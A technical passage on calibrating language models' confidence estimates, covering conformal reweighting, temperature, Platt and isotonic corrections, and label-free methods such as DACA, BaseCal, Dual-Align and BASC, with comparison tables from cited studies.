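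Their solution gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. It needs a batch of questions from the new domain, but not their answers. A classifier learns to tell old questions from new ones, and each labelled question $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{P(\text{new domain} \mid x_i)}{P(\text{old domain} \mid x_i)}$$

The threshold is then the lowest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_{i} w_i + \lambda\Bigr)$$

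where $s_i$ is the score of question $i$ and $\lambda$ is the largest weight. If all weights are equal, this is the standard method.

The term $\lambda$ makes the sets larger when few labelled questions are relevant. Suppose eight of them resemble the new domain and have equal weights, and the rest have weight zero. Together the eight make up only 8/9 (89%) of the total on the right, so no threshold reaches 90% and the set must contain every option. This set doesn't help choose an answer, but it correctly indicates that the old labels provide too little information about the new domain.

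Reweighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for all 16 models. It helped most on the pairs where the standard method fell furthest short, but it also made the sets somewhat larger. It relies on similar questions having similar scores in both domains, so it can adapt to a change in the mix of subjects but not to a change in the facts. Lin and colleagues leave outdated knowledge for future work.

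Conformal methods can also choose which single answers to release. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) moved a conformal threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC, a set of science questions. Without labels from ARC, the threshold was so strict that the Qwen and Gemma models answered nothing. In the move from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, no answers passed under any of four strategies. The paper attributes this to the difference between the datasets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one of the strategies used only labels from TriviaQA. The confidence score was probably too weak, or the labels too few, to meet the required error rate.

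### Checking a new domain

An evaluator can start by splitting the labelled results already at hand by subject, difficulty, language, format and, for facts that change, date. The signed gap for each group is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The sign matters because gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 in two equally large groups cancel in the total but call for opposite corrections. With 20 groups, about one gap will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so a surprising group is worth checking on fresh questions.

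These groups can also show how well a correction fitted on some of them works on the others. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other outputs, includes a design that fits a correction on every domain except one and applies it to the one left out. Repeating this for each domain gives a rough estimate of the error to expect on a domain with no labelled data.

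The next step is to label a random sample from the new domain, because a sample of answers that users complained about would make the model look worse than it is. With 200 answers and an accuracy of about 70%, the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 6 points either way. That is enough to detect a drop like Llama's on GSMHard, but not a shift of 3 points. Very low accuracy requires more labels. The models in *CALIBER* got only about 5% of SimpleQA right, so a sample of 200 would contain about ten right answers, and any measure of ranking would depend on those ten.

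The next step is to use the sample to compare the raw confidence, the old correction, a refitted correction, and a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. This means fitting the last two on one half of the sample and comparing the Brier scores of all four on the other half. If the old correction does as well as the refitted one, it can stay. If the refitted one is clearly better, the correction should be refitted on the whole sample. With very few labels, it is safer to keep the shape of the old correction and adjust only its level, as the term $U_s$ does for a group. If none of the other three scores better than the constant, the confidence doesn't identify the wrong answers in this domain, and a different estimator is needed.

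A new version of the model needs the same check even if the questions haven't changed, because its logits may be on a different scale, as Qwen's and Llama's were.

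## Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples

A developer can use a few dozen to a few thousand labelled questions to fit a correction that turns a model's probabilities into better confidence estimates without changing the model. The simplest corrections have one or two adjustable numbers and can be fitted in about a second.

### The procedure

The developer first chooses the model version, prompt, answer format and estimator, and collects labelled questions like those the system will receive, because corrections often fail on other models or in new domains (see "How miscalibration changes with subject, difficulty and language"). The developer then randomly splits the questions into a fitting set and a test set.

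The next step is to choose a mapping from the model's probabilities to new ones, and to find the parameters that give the lowest log loss on the fitting set:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $q_\theta$ stands for the corrected probabilities, $\theta$ for the parameters of the mapping, and $y_i$ for the right answer to question $x_i$. Log loss suits this purpose because, unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule.

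Finally, the developer applies the mapping to the test set and compares the corrected confidences with the raw ones. A good score on the fitting set is only weak evidence that the mapping works on new data, because a flexible mapping can fit chance patterns in the examples used to fit it.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number $T$ before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that this is equivalent to raising the original probabilities $p_k$ to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one:

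$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A developer can therefore apply temperature scaling to a closed model, as long as its API returns the probabilities of all the answer options.

Finding the best temperature is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the log loss is a convex function of $1/T$. It has a single minimum if the model got at least one question in the fitting set wrong. At that minimum, the log loss equals the average entropy of the corrected distributions, so the model is on average as uncertain as its results warrant. The statistician David Cox used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes were calibrated. If the best $T$ is above 1, the original probabilities were too extreme.

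In the idealised example of reward training with $\beta = 0.1$ (see "How post-training makes token probabilities overconfident"), an answer that was right 70% of the time ended up with a probability of 0.992. Training raised its log-odds from 0.85 to 4.85, so a temperature of 4.85 / 0.85, or about 5.7, brings the probability back to 0.70. The table applies this temperature to other groups of questions after the same training.

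| Accuracy of the top answer | Probability after reward training | After dividing by T = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.769 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.86 |

Using a single temperature for all groups corrects most of the error, but it leaves the last group underconfident by 4 points. That group needs a temperature of only 4.6, because training multiplied its log-odds by a smaller factor.

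Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, and therefore the model's accuracy. With two options, it also keeps the order of the questions by confidence. With more options, it can change that order:

| Logits of the four options | Top probability at T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.870 | 0.599 |
| 2, 0.2, −10, −10 | 0.858 | 0.708 |

At the higher temperature, the top answer to the first question loses probability to three likely alternatives, while the top answer to the second question has only one. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC, so it is worth recomputing AUROC afterwards.

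In an early experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They described the experiment as a quick one and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

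### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset:

$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is a score for the answer. For P(True), $z$ can be the log-odds of "True" against "False". For any other confidence $c$, $z$ can be $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The fit requires only labels for whether each answer was right, whereas temperature scaling over several options requires labels for which option was right.

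The offset $b$ moves every confidence up or down, which temperature scaling can't do. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.5 for answers that are right 80% of the time, the log-odds are 0, and dividing 0 by any temperature leaves it at 0. Platt scaling can raise the probability to 0.8 with an offset of 1.39.

Platt scaling's two parameters still can't match every curve. In the reward-training example, a slope of 0.25 and an offset of −0.38 restore the 0.70 and 0.90 groups, but they lower the 0.60 group to 0.56 and the 0.55 group to 0.48. Platt scaling keeps the order of the answers as long as the slope is positive, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

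### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. As *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it, the method finds the step function $f$ that never decreases and has the lowest squared error:

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the method minimises the Brier score on the fitting set.

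To compute the function, sort the answers by confidence and start with each answer's own outcome. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average, and repeat until the values never fall. Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and the first and third are wrong. The outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second value is higher than the third, so both become 0.5, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

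Isotonic regression could restore all four groups in the reward-training example if it had enough labels, because their order is still correct. With few labels it overfits, and here it assigns complete certainty to three of the five answers. It can also give the same probability to answers that had different confidences, such as those at 0.90 and 0.95.

### Fitted corrections on mathematics

Ma and colleagues fitted these corrections for the five models in their mathematics tests. They used temperature scaling as their version of Platt scaling. The table shows the results for the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens' probabilities.

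| Model and dataset | Fitted T | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.82 | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 2.37 | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 1.74 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSMHard | 2.27 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled), GSM8K | 1.68 | 0.304 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled), GSMHard | 2.15 | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
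| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 3.19 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSMHard | 3.62 | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 3.90 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 4.48 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both reduced ECE in every row, and isotonic regression reduced it more. Every model needed a higher temperature on GSMHard than on GSM8K, because its accuracy fell but its confidence didn't. No single temperature would suit both datasets, whereas one temperature was enough in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment.

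Guo and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for image classifiers. On photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression lowered it to 5.0%. But isotonic regression fitted a separate curve for each of the 100 classes, using 5,000 held-out photographs in total. Ma and colleagues needed only one curve, from confidence to the chance of being right, and had between 700 and 7,473 labelled answers to fit it.

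The advantage of isotonic regression also depends on the method it is compared with. Ma and colleagues applied Platt scaling with both a slope and an offset to P(True). It had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in eight of 15 pairs of model and dataset, and a higher ECE in six.

Correction removes most of the differences in ECE between estimators. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the ECE of six estimators ranged from 0.053 to 0.166 before correction and from 0.054 to 0.062 after isotonic regression. A low raw ECE is therefore a weak reason to choose an estimator when labels are available, and how well the estimator separates right from wrong answers matters more.

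The remaining error of about 0.055 is larger than chance would explain, since chance would produce an ECE of at most about 0.03 on a test set of this size. The error was also nearly the same for all six estimators. A likely cause is the fitting set, which consisted of GSM8K's public training questions. If Llama was about 5 points more accurate on those than on the test questions, perhaps because it had seen similar text in training, every correction would leave its confidence about 5 points too high on the test questions. Fitting on private or recent questions would reduce this risk.

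### How many labels a correction needs

When Ma and colleagues varied the number of labels for Llama 3.1 8B, 50 were enough to improve calibration substantially. GSMHard required fewer labels than the two easier datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP. They attribute this to the fact that a small random sample from an easy dataset contains mostly confident right answers, which reveal little about overconfidence. In a sample of 50 answers, Llama would be expected to make about 32 errors on GSMHard and 9 on GSM8K, while Qwen3 8B would make only about 2 on GSM8K.

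Easy datasets also have less calibration error to remove. With 50 labels, the measured accuracy for Llama is typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points on either dataset. That is small compared with the raw ECE of 0.622 on the harder dataset, but it is a quarter or more of the raw ECE of 0.166 on the easier one. For Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, the typical sampling error is about 2 points and the raw ECE is 0.042, so a correction from 50 labels could easily increase the calibration error.

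Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the wrong answers. A developer can't tell which answers are wrong before labelling them, but can label more of the low-confidence answers, which are more likely to be wrong. Each label then needs a weight of one divided by the answer's chance of selection. Without these weights, the correction would be fitted to an accuracy that is too low.

### A temperature for each token

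The correction can be extended to vary with the text. Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, but it raised the ECE of the image classifier above to 25.5%. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the matrix would have about a billion entries. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear type that never changes the model's answers.

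Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, keep the single temperature but predict a new one for each token. Their method, ATS, works as follows:

1. Run the chat model on a set of instructions with good responses, and record its last hidden state (the internal numbers from which it computes the logits) at each position.
2. Feed these states to a small added network, which outputs a number $\tau$ for each position.
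3. Multiply the logits at that position by $e^{\tau}$, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of $e^{-\tau}$.
4. Train the added network, leaving the chat model unchanged, with a loss that depends on whether the model's top token matches the next token in the response.

If the top token matches, the loss is $-(1-\alpha)\ln q_y$, where $q_y$ is the corrected probability of the response's token. This rewards higher confidence. If it doesn't match, the loss is

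$$-\frac{\alpha}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V}\ln q_k$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size. This pushes the distribution towards giving all tokens equal probability.

The weight $\alpha$ affects how confident the corrected model is. Suppose the top token matches with probability $a$, and the model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over a large vocabulary. The expected loss is then lowest when the top token's probability $q$ satisfies

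$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives $q = a$, which is calibrated. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a token that matches 70% of the time would get a probability of 0.95. Xie and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.5$ by experiment. On MMLU, ECE was 0.197 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.125 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 lowered ECE further, to 0.113, but did worse on TriviaQA.

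They trained ATS on general instructions with responses from GPT-4, then tested it on three question sets. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column is the Brier score obtained by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

| Dataset | ECE: raw | One temperature | ATS | Brier: raw | One temperature | ATS | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
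| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.295 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.239 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

ATS had much lower errors than a single temperature on all three sets, and it beat the constant on two of them. But the single temperature was at a disadvantage because Xie and colleagues fitted it to every token of the same general responses. Most of those tokens are ordinary words, so the best temperature for them may not suit the few tokens that state an answer. ATS can give those few tokens a different temperature, which is its main advantage when no labelled questions are available for the task. However, it learns from whether tokens match one particular response, and a mismatch may only be a harmless difference in wording.

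### A temperature for each task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict one temperature for a whole task. They need labelled questions from other tasks, but only unlabelled prompts from the new one. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the labelled tasks and draw a batch of its questions.
2. Feed the language model's internal features for each prompt, $\phi(x)$, to a small network $\psi$ that outputs a positive number.
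3. Average these numbers to get the task's temperature, and divide the logits by it.
4. Compute the log loss on the right answers, add a mild penalty that keeps the temperature from becoming extreme, and adjust $\psi$ to reduce the total.

For a new task with $N$ unlabelled prompts, the temperature is

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr)$$

Shen and colleagues trained the network on 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. The table gives average results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The Brier scores cover all four options, so they aren't comparable with those in the ATS table.

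| Correction | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature from the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| A temperature from the subject's own labels | 0.062 | 0.161 |

Thermometer reduced ECE on all 57 subjects. The last row is a best case, because Shen and colleagues fitted those temperatures to the test questions. Any reasonable temperature gave most of the improvement in Brier score. A single temperature fitted to other exam subjects achieved about the same ECE as ATS had on MMLU with the same model, though the prompts and the averaging may differ. This supports the view that ATS's large lead over a single temperature came partly from the text used to fit that single temperature.

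Thermometer was better than ordinary temperature scaling when the new subject had fewer than about 30 labels. Its advantage depends on having enough related tasks to learn from. ECE fell sharply as the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. On a more varied set of 23 BIG-Bench tasks, Thermometer was no better than one shared temperature, within the margin of error.

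For free-text answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its response was correct, then adjusted the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On six question sets, average ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.065, compared with 0.071 for one shared temperature. Using a separate temperature for each question did slightly worse than averaging the predicted temperatures over the task, perhaps because averaging removes noise from the individual predictions. All these tests of ATS and Thermometer used older models that didn't reason at length before answering.

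### Signs of a bad fit

The number of wrong answers in the fitting set matters more than the number of labels. If the set has no wrong answers, raising every top answer's probability lowers the log loss, so the best temperature is zero and the correction makes the model completely certain. With an accuracy of 95.8%, like Qwen3 8B's on GSM8K, a sample of 20 answers has a 42% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 50 has a 12% chance. As safeguards, Mattei and Loureiro mention requiring $T$ to be at least 1 or adding a small penalty to the fit. Requiring $T$ to be at least 1 prevents the correction from increasing confidence, but it also prevents it from fixing real underconfidence.

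Overfitting in an isotonic curve is visible in its steps. A high step based on only three or four answers is mostly due to chance, and no small sample can justify a step at exactly 0 or 1. The log loss is infinite if even one test answer is correct where the curve gives 0 or wrong where it gives 1. Refitting the curve on resamples of the fitting set shows which steps are stable.

A negative slope is a warning sign in Platt scaling, because the correction then gives lower confidence to the answers that the model rated more likely to be true. Ma and colleagues got a slope of −0.30 and an offset of 6.02 when they fitted P(True) for Qwen3 4B on SVAMP. ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032, because the corrected confidences were closer to the model's accuracy on average.

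A large drop in ECE can also come with almost no improvement in Brier score. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the answer-token probabilities from 0.062 to 0.019, but the Brier score only from 0.062 to 0.059. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.058. The correction mainly lowered nearly all the confidences from about 1 to about 0.94.

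ECE and the Brier score can rank corrections differently. On GSMHard, isotonic regression gave the same model a lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.077 against 0.131) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.217 against 0.210). In Xie and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA, ATS lowered ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score at 0.200, while a single temperature reached almost the same ECE, 0.065, and improved the Brier score to 0.185. In both cases, choosing by ECE alone would have selected the correction with the less accurate probabilities.

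## Correcting the probabilities without labels

In fields such as medicine, only experts can label answers, and their time is expensive. Unlabelled questions are much easier to get, because every system in use collects them. Some methods use them to bring a post-trained model's probabilities closer to those of its base model, whose probabilities usually match its accuracy on direct questions. Other methods compare repeated responses from the same model or change the prompt.

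### Matching the base model where both models agree

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a temperature with a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. Run the base model and the post-trained model on unlabelled questions from the task, and record the probability of each option.
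2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.
3. Find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on those questions.
4. Divide the post-trained model's logits by this temperature on all later questions.

The third step minimises the average KL divergence over the set $A$ of questions kept:

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\sum_i p_i(x)\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x;T)}$$

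Here $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$, and $q_i$ is the post-trained model's probability at temperature $T$. This is the same as temperature scaling with labels, except that the base model's probabilities replace the correct answers. Once $T$ is fixed, the system can run without the base model.

Luo and colleagues drop questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree, because the base model's confidence applies only to its own answer. Suppose the base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. The post-trained model picks the same answer on 80 questions and is right on 64 of them. On the other 20, the base model gets 6 right and the post-trained model gets 10 right. The post-trained model is therefore right on 74 questions, so copying the base model's confidence of 0.70 would make it underconfident by 4 percentage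 points. Fitting a temperature to all 100 questions would lower its confidence further, because on the 20 disagreements the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of at most 0.30.

DACA also doesn't use agreement between the two models as a sign that an answer is right. In the example, the models are right on 80% of the 80 questions DACA keeps, but the fit still pulls confidence towards 0.70, which is too low. If the post-trained model also gives about 0.70 to its other 20 answers, it is overconfident by 20 points on those. The two errors partly cancel, so the overall ECE can be low despite both.

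In the MMLU tests, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with labels lowered it to 0.097. Labels probably did worse because MMLU's validation set has only about 27 questions per subject, so right and wrong answers give a noisy estimate of the temperature. The base model's probabilities carry more information per question. The test sets are small too, at about 250 questions per subject on average, so much of the remaining 0.086 may come from ECE's upward bias in small samples. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that they didn't split by subject, DACA lowered the ECE of Llama 3 70B from 0.198 to 0.035, and temperature scaling with labels lowered it to 0.036.

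They also tested public versions of Llama 3.1 8B from three stages of post-training. On MedMCQA, the uncorrected ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO, and 0.252 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nearly all of the increase after fine-tuning came from DPO here. DACA reduced the three versions' ECE to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060, respectively.

The reference model can come from another model family. GPT-4o has no public base model, so Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B. This lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. The ECE fell to 0.080 when the reference was Llama 3 8B and to 0.078 when it was Qwen2.5 7B.

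For free-text answers, they applied the same procedure to P(True) on TruthfulQA. The ECE of Qwen2.5 32B fell from 0.310 to 0.052, but its Brier score was still 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. All six models in this test scored worse than 0.25 after correction. DACA therefore removed much of the overconfidence, but the corrected confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

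### Can a disagreement make the best temperature infinite?

Luo and colleagues also make a stronger claim about disagreements. They argue that if a question has $k$ options and the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below $1/k$, the best temperature for that question is infinite. This is true for two options but not always for more.

To see why, write $b = 1/T$ and let $g_i$ be the post-trained model's logits. The KL divergence for one question is a convex function of $b$, and its slope is

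$$\sum_i q_i\,g_i - \sum_i p_i\,g_i$$

An infinite temperature means $b = 0$, where every $q_i$ equals $1/k$. This is the best value only if the slope there is zero or positive, which requires

$$\sum_i p_i\,g_i \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_i g_i$$

The average logit weighted by the base model's probabilities must not exceed the unweighted average. With two options, this holds when the base model gives the higher probability to the option with the lower logit.

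The claim fails for three options with post-trained logits of 2, 1.9 and −10 and base probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. It should apply, because the models disagree and the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/3. But the weighted average of the logits is 1.81, which is above the plain average of −2.03, so the best temperature is finite. It is about 3.2 and gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. An infinite temperature would give the third option a probability of 1/3, although both models give it at most 0.01. The proof by Luo and colleagues assumes that the divergence keeps falling as the temperature rises, but in this example the divergence increases once the temperature passes about 3.2.

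There is still a practical reason to drop disagreements, though a weaker one. Even in this example, the best temperature is well above 1, and a group of questions like it can raise the shared temperature too far.

### Reading the response with the base model

DACA changes the scale of the post-trained model's probabilities. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, replace them with the base model's probabilities instead, which also works for free text. The simpler of their two versions, re-evaluation, feeds the post-trained model's response to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model gives to its tokens:

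$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The base model doesn't generate anything, so this takes one extra pass per response, but the system has to keep both models in memory. The other version, projection, avoids the need to keep both in memory by training a linear map from the post-trained model's last hidden state to the base model's last hidden state for the same text. In use, the system applies the map and then the base model's output layer, which adds little computation. Training the map requires unlabelled questions, the post-trained model's responses and the weights of both models.

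The table gives the ECE for two of the three models that Tan and colleagues tested. NQ is Natural Questions.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Re-evaluation | Projection | DACA | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | – | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | – | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
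| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 | – | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 | – | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.226 |

Both versions of BaseCal did nearly as well on TriviaQA as a temperature fitted with labels, but left large errors on Natural Questions. On MMLU, re-evaluation did slightly better than DACA. The temperature fitted with labels had a high error for Qwen on MMLU, probably because it was poorly fitted, since DACA also uses a single temperature and reached an error of 0.070.

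A likely reason for the errors on Natural Questions is that BaseCal averages the base model's probabilities over all tokens in a reply. Suppose a reply has six tokens, and the base model gives 0.98 to each of the five predictable ones and 0.70 to the one that names the answer. The average is 0.93, even if the answer has exactly a 0.70 chance of being right. Chat phrases that are unusual in ordinary text lower the average.

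The projection transferred well to new questions. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one of four question sets and applied it to another with Llama 3.1 8B, its average ECE was about the same as when they trained it on the target set. In the same test, the ECE of a temperature fitted with labels rose by 0.089 on average. However, that temperature started from a much lower ECE on most of the sets, so its ECE had more room to rise.

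The linear projection recovers most of the benefit of running the base model, which suggests that the post-trained model's hidden states still contain much of the information in the base model's forecast.

### Comparing the models layer by layer

DACA discards the questions on which the two models disagree. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to use them. Its method, Dual-Align, converts the hidden state at every layer of each model into probabilities for the answer options. The two models' probabilities stay similar through the network when the models agree on the final answer, but usually separate sharply at one layer when they disagree.

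Dual-Align finds that layer, $l^*$, and measures how the post-trained model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{ISE} = -\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} w_l \ln w_l \qquad w_l = \frac{e^{v_l/T}}{\sum_{j=l^*}^{L} e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_l$ is the logit of the chosen option at layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer. When this entropy is low, a few layers have much higher logits than the rest. The method fits one temperature to match both the base model's final probabilities and its layer entropy. It gives more weight to matching the entropy on questions where the models diverge more sharply.

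The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

For Llama, a version that matched only the final probabilities, on both agreements and disagreements, had an ECE of 0.103. This is worse than DACA's ECE and supports dropping disagreements when final probabilities are the only target.

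It is less clear why matching layer entropies should help. Layer entropy isn't a probability of being right, and the proof assumes that the base model's layer entropy determines the correct scale for each question, which is most of what has to be proved. The evidence for Dual-Align is therefore empirical. On MedMCQA, its advantage over DACA was small for Llama (0.047 versus 0.051), and it left Gemma at 0.129, compared with 0.069 for calibration with labels.

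### Agreement between two responses

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* needs no base model. Its method, BASC, uses the post-trained model's agreement with itself as a stand-in for correctness. Estimating how often a model repeats an answer normally takes many samples per question, but BASC takes only two and pools them over questions:

1. Sample two responses to each unlabelled question.
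2. Record a confidence score for one response, such as its average token probability, and whether the other response gives the same answer (1) or a different one (0).
3. Fit an isotonic regression from the score to these zeros and ones.
4. In use, generate one response, compute its score and look up the fitted value.

A single 0 or 1 gives little information about one question. But if 100 responses have scores near 0.95 and 80 of them agree with the other response to the same question, the model repeats answers with that score about 80% of the time, so BASC replaces 0.95 with 0.80. An extended version first trains a small classifier on the model's last hidden state to predict agreement, then corrects the classifier's score, which is more informative.

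The tests covered nine reasoning models on two sets of mathematics questions and six of those models on three sets of factual questions, with 400 unlabelled questions per set for fitting. The table gives averages over all 36 combinations of model and question set.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, geometric mean | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
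| BASC with a trained score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Share of 100 samples that agree | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Trained score, fitted with labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Applying BASC to token probabilities gives the lowest ECE without labels, but it barely changes how well the score ranks answers. Sampling 100 responses at inference time ranks them far better but takes 100 times the compute. BASC did about as well with features from a separate small model as with hidden states, so it also suits closed models.

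Corrections fitted on one kind of question gave mixed results on another:

| Change between fitting and use | Token probabilities, ECE | BASC on token probabilities, ECE | BASC with a trained score, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Mathematics set | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Factual question set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The trained score held up better in all three cases, though its gain on mathematics was very small. With either version, collecting new pairs of responses from the new domain is safer, and these pairs need no labels.

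With enough questions, BASC's confidence is mathematically guaranteed to match how often the model repeats its answers. The bound on the mismatch shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee covers only agreement, and more data will not close the gap between agreement and correctness. If a model repeats the same myth in every sample, BASC will give it a confidence near 1. On the factual questions, even the agreement among 100 samples had an ECE of 0.144.

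### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Work before use | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Option probabilities from the model and from any base model | One pass through both models per question | None |
| Dual-Align | Weights of the model and its base model | One pass through both, recording every layer | None |
| BaseCal, re-evaluation | The response text and the base model | None | One pass through the base model |
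| BaseCal, projection | Weights of the model and its base model | One pass through both per response, then training a linear map | A linear map and an output layer |
| BASC | Two responses per question and a confidence score | About 800 responses in the tests | None, or a small classifier |

For multiple-choice questions answered directly, DACA is the easiest to set up, and Dual-Align is worth trying if DACA leaves too much error and the weights are available. BaseCal suits short factual answers. BASC is the better choice for models that reason before answering.

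### When the base model is a poor reference

DACA, BaseCal and Dual-Align can all copy the base model's calibration errors. For example, matching a base model that is underconfident after step-by-step reasoning will make the post-trained model underconfident too. *Binary Agreement* reports that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models it tested.

Common misconceptions cause the opposite error. If both models choose the same myth and the base model gives it a probability of 0.8, DACA keeps the question because the models agree, and pulls the post-trained model's confidence towards 0.8 even though the answer is wrong. A shared preference for one answer letter can have a similar effect.

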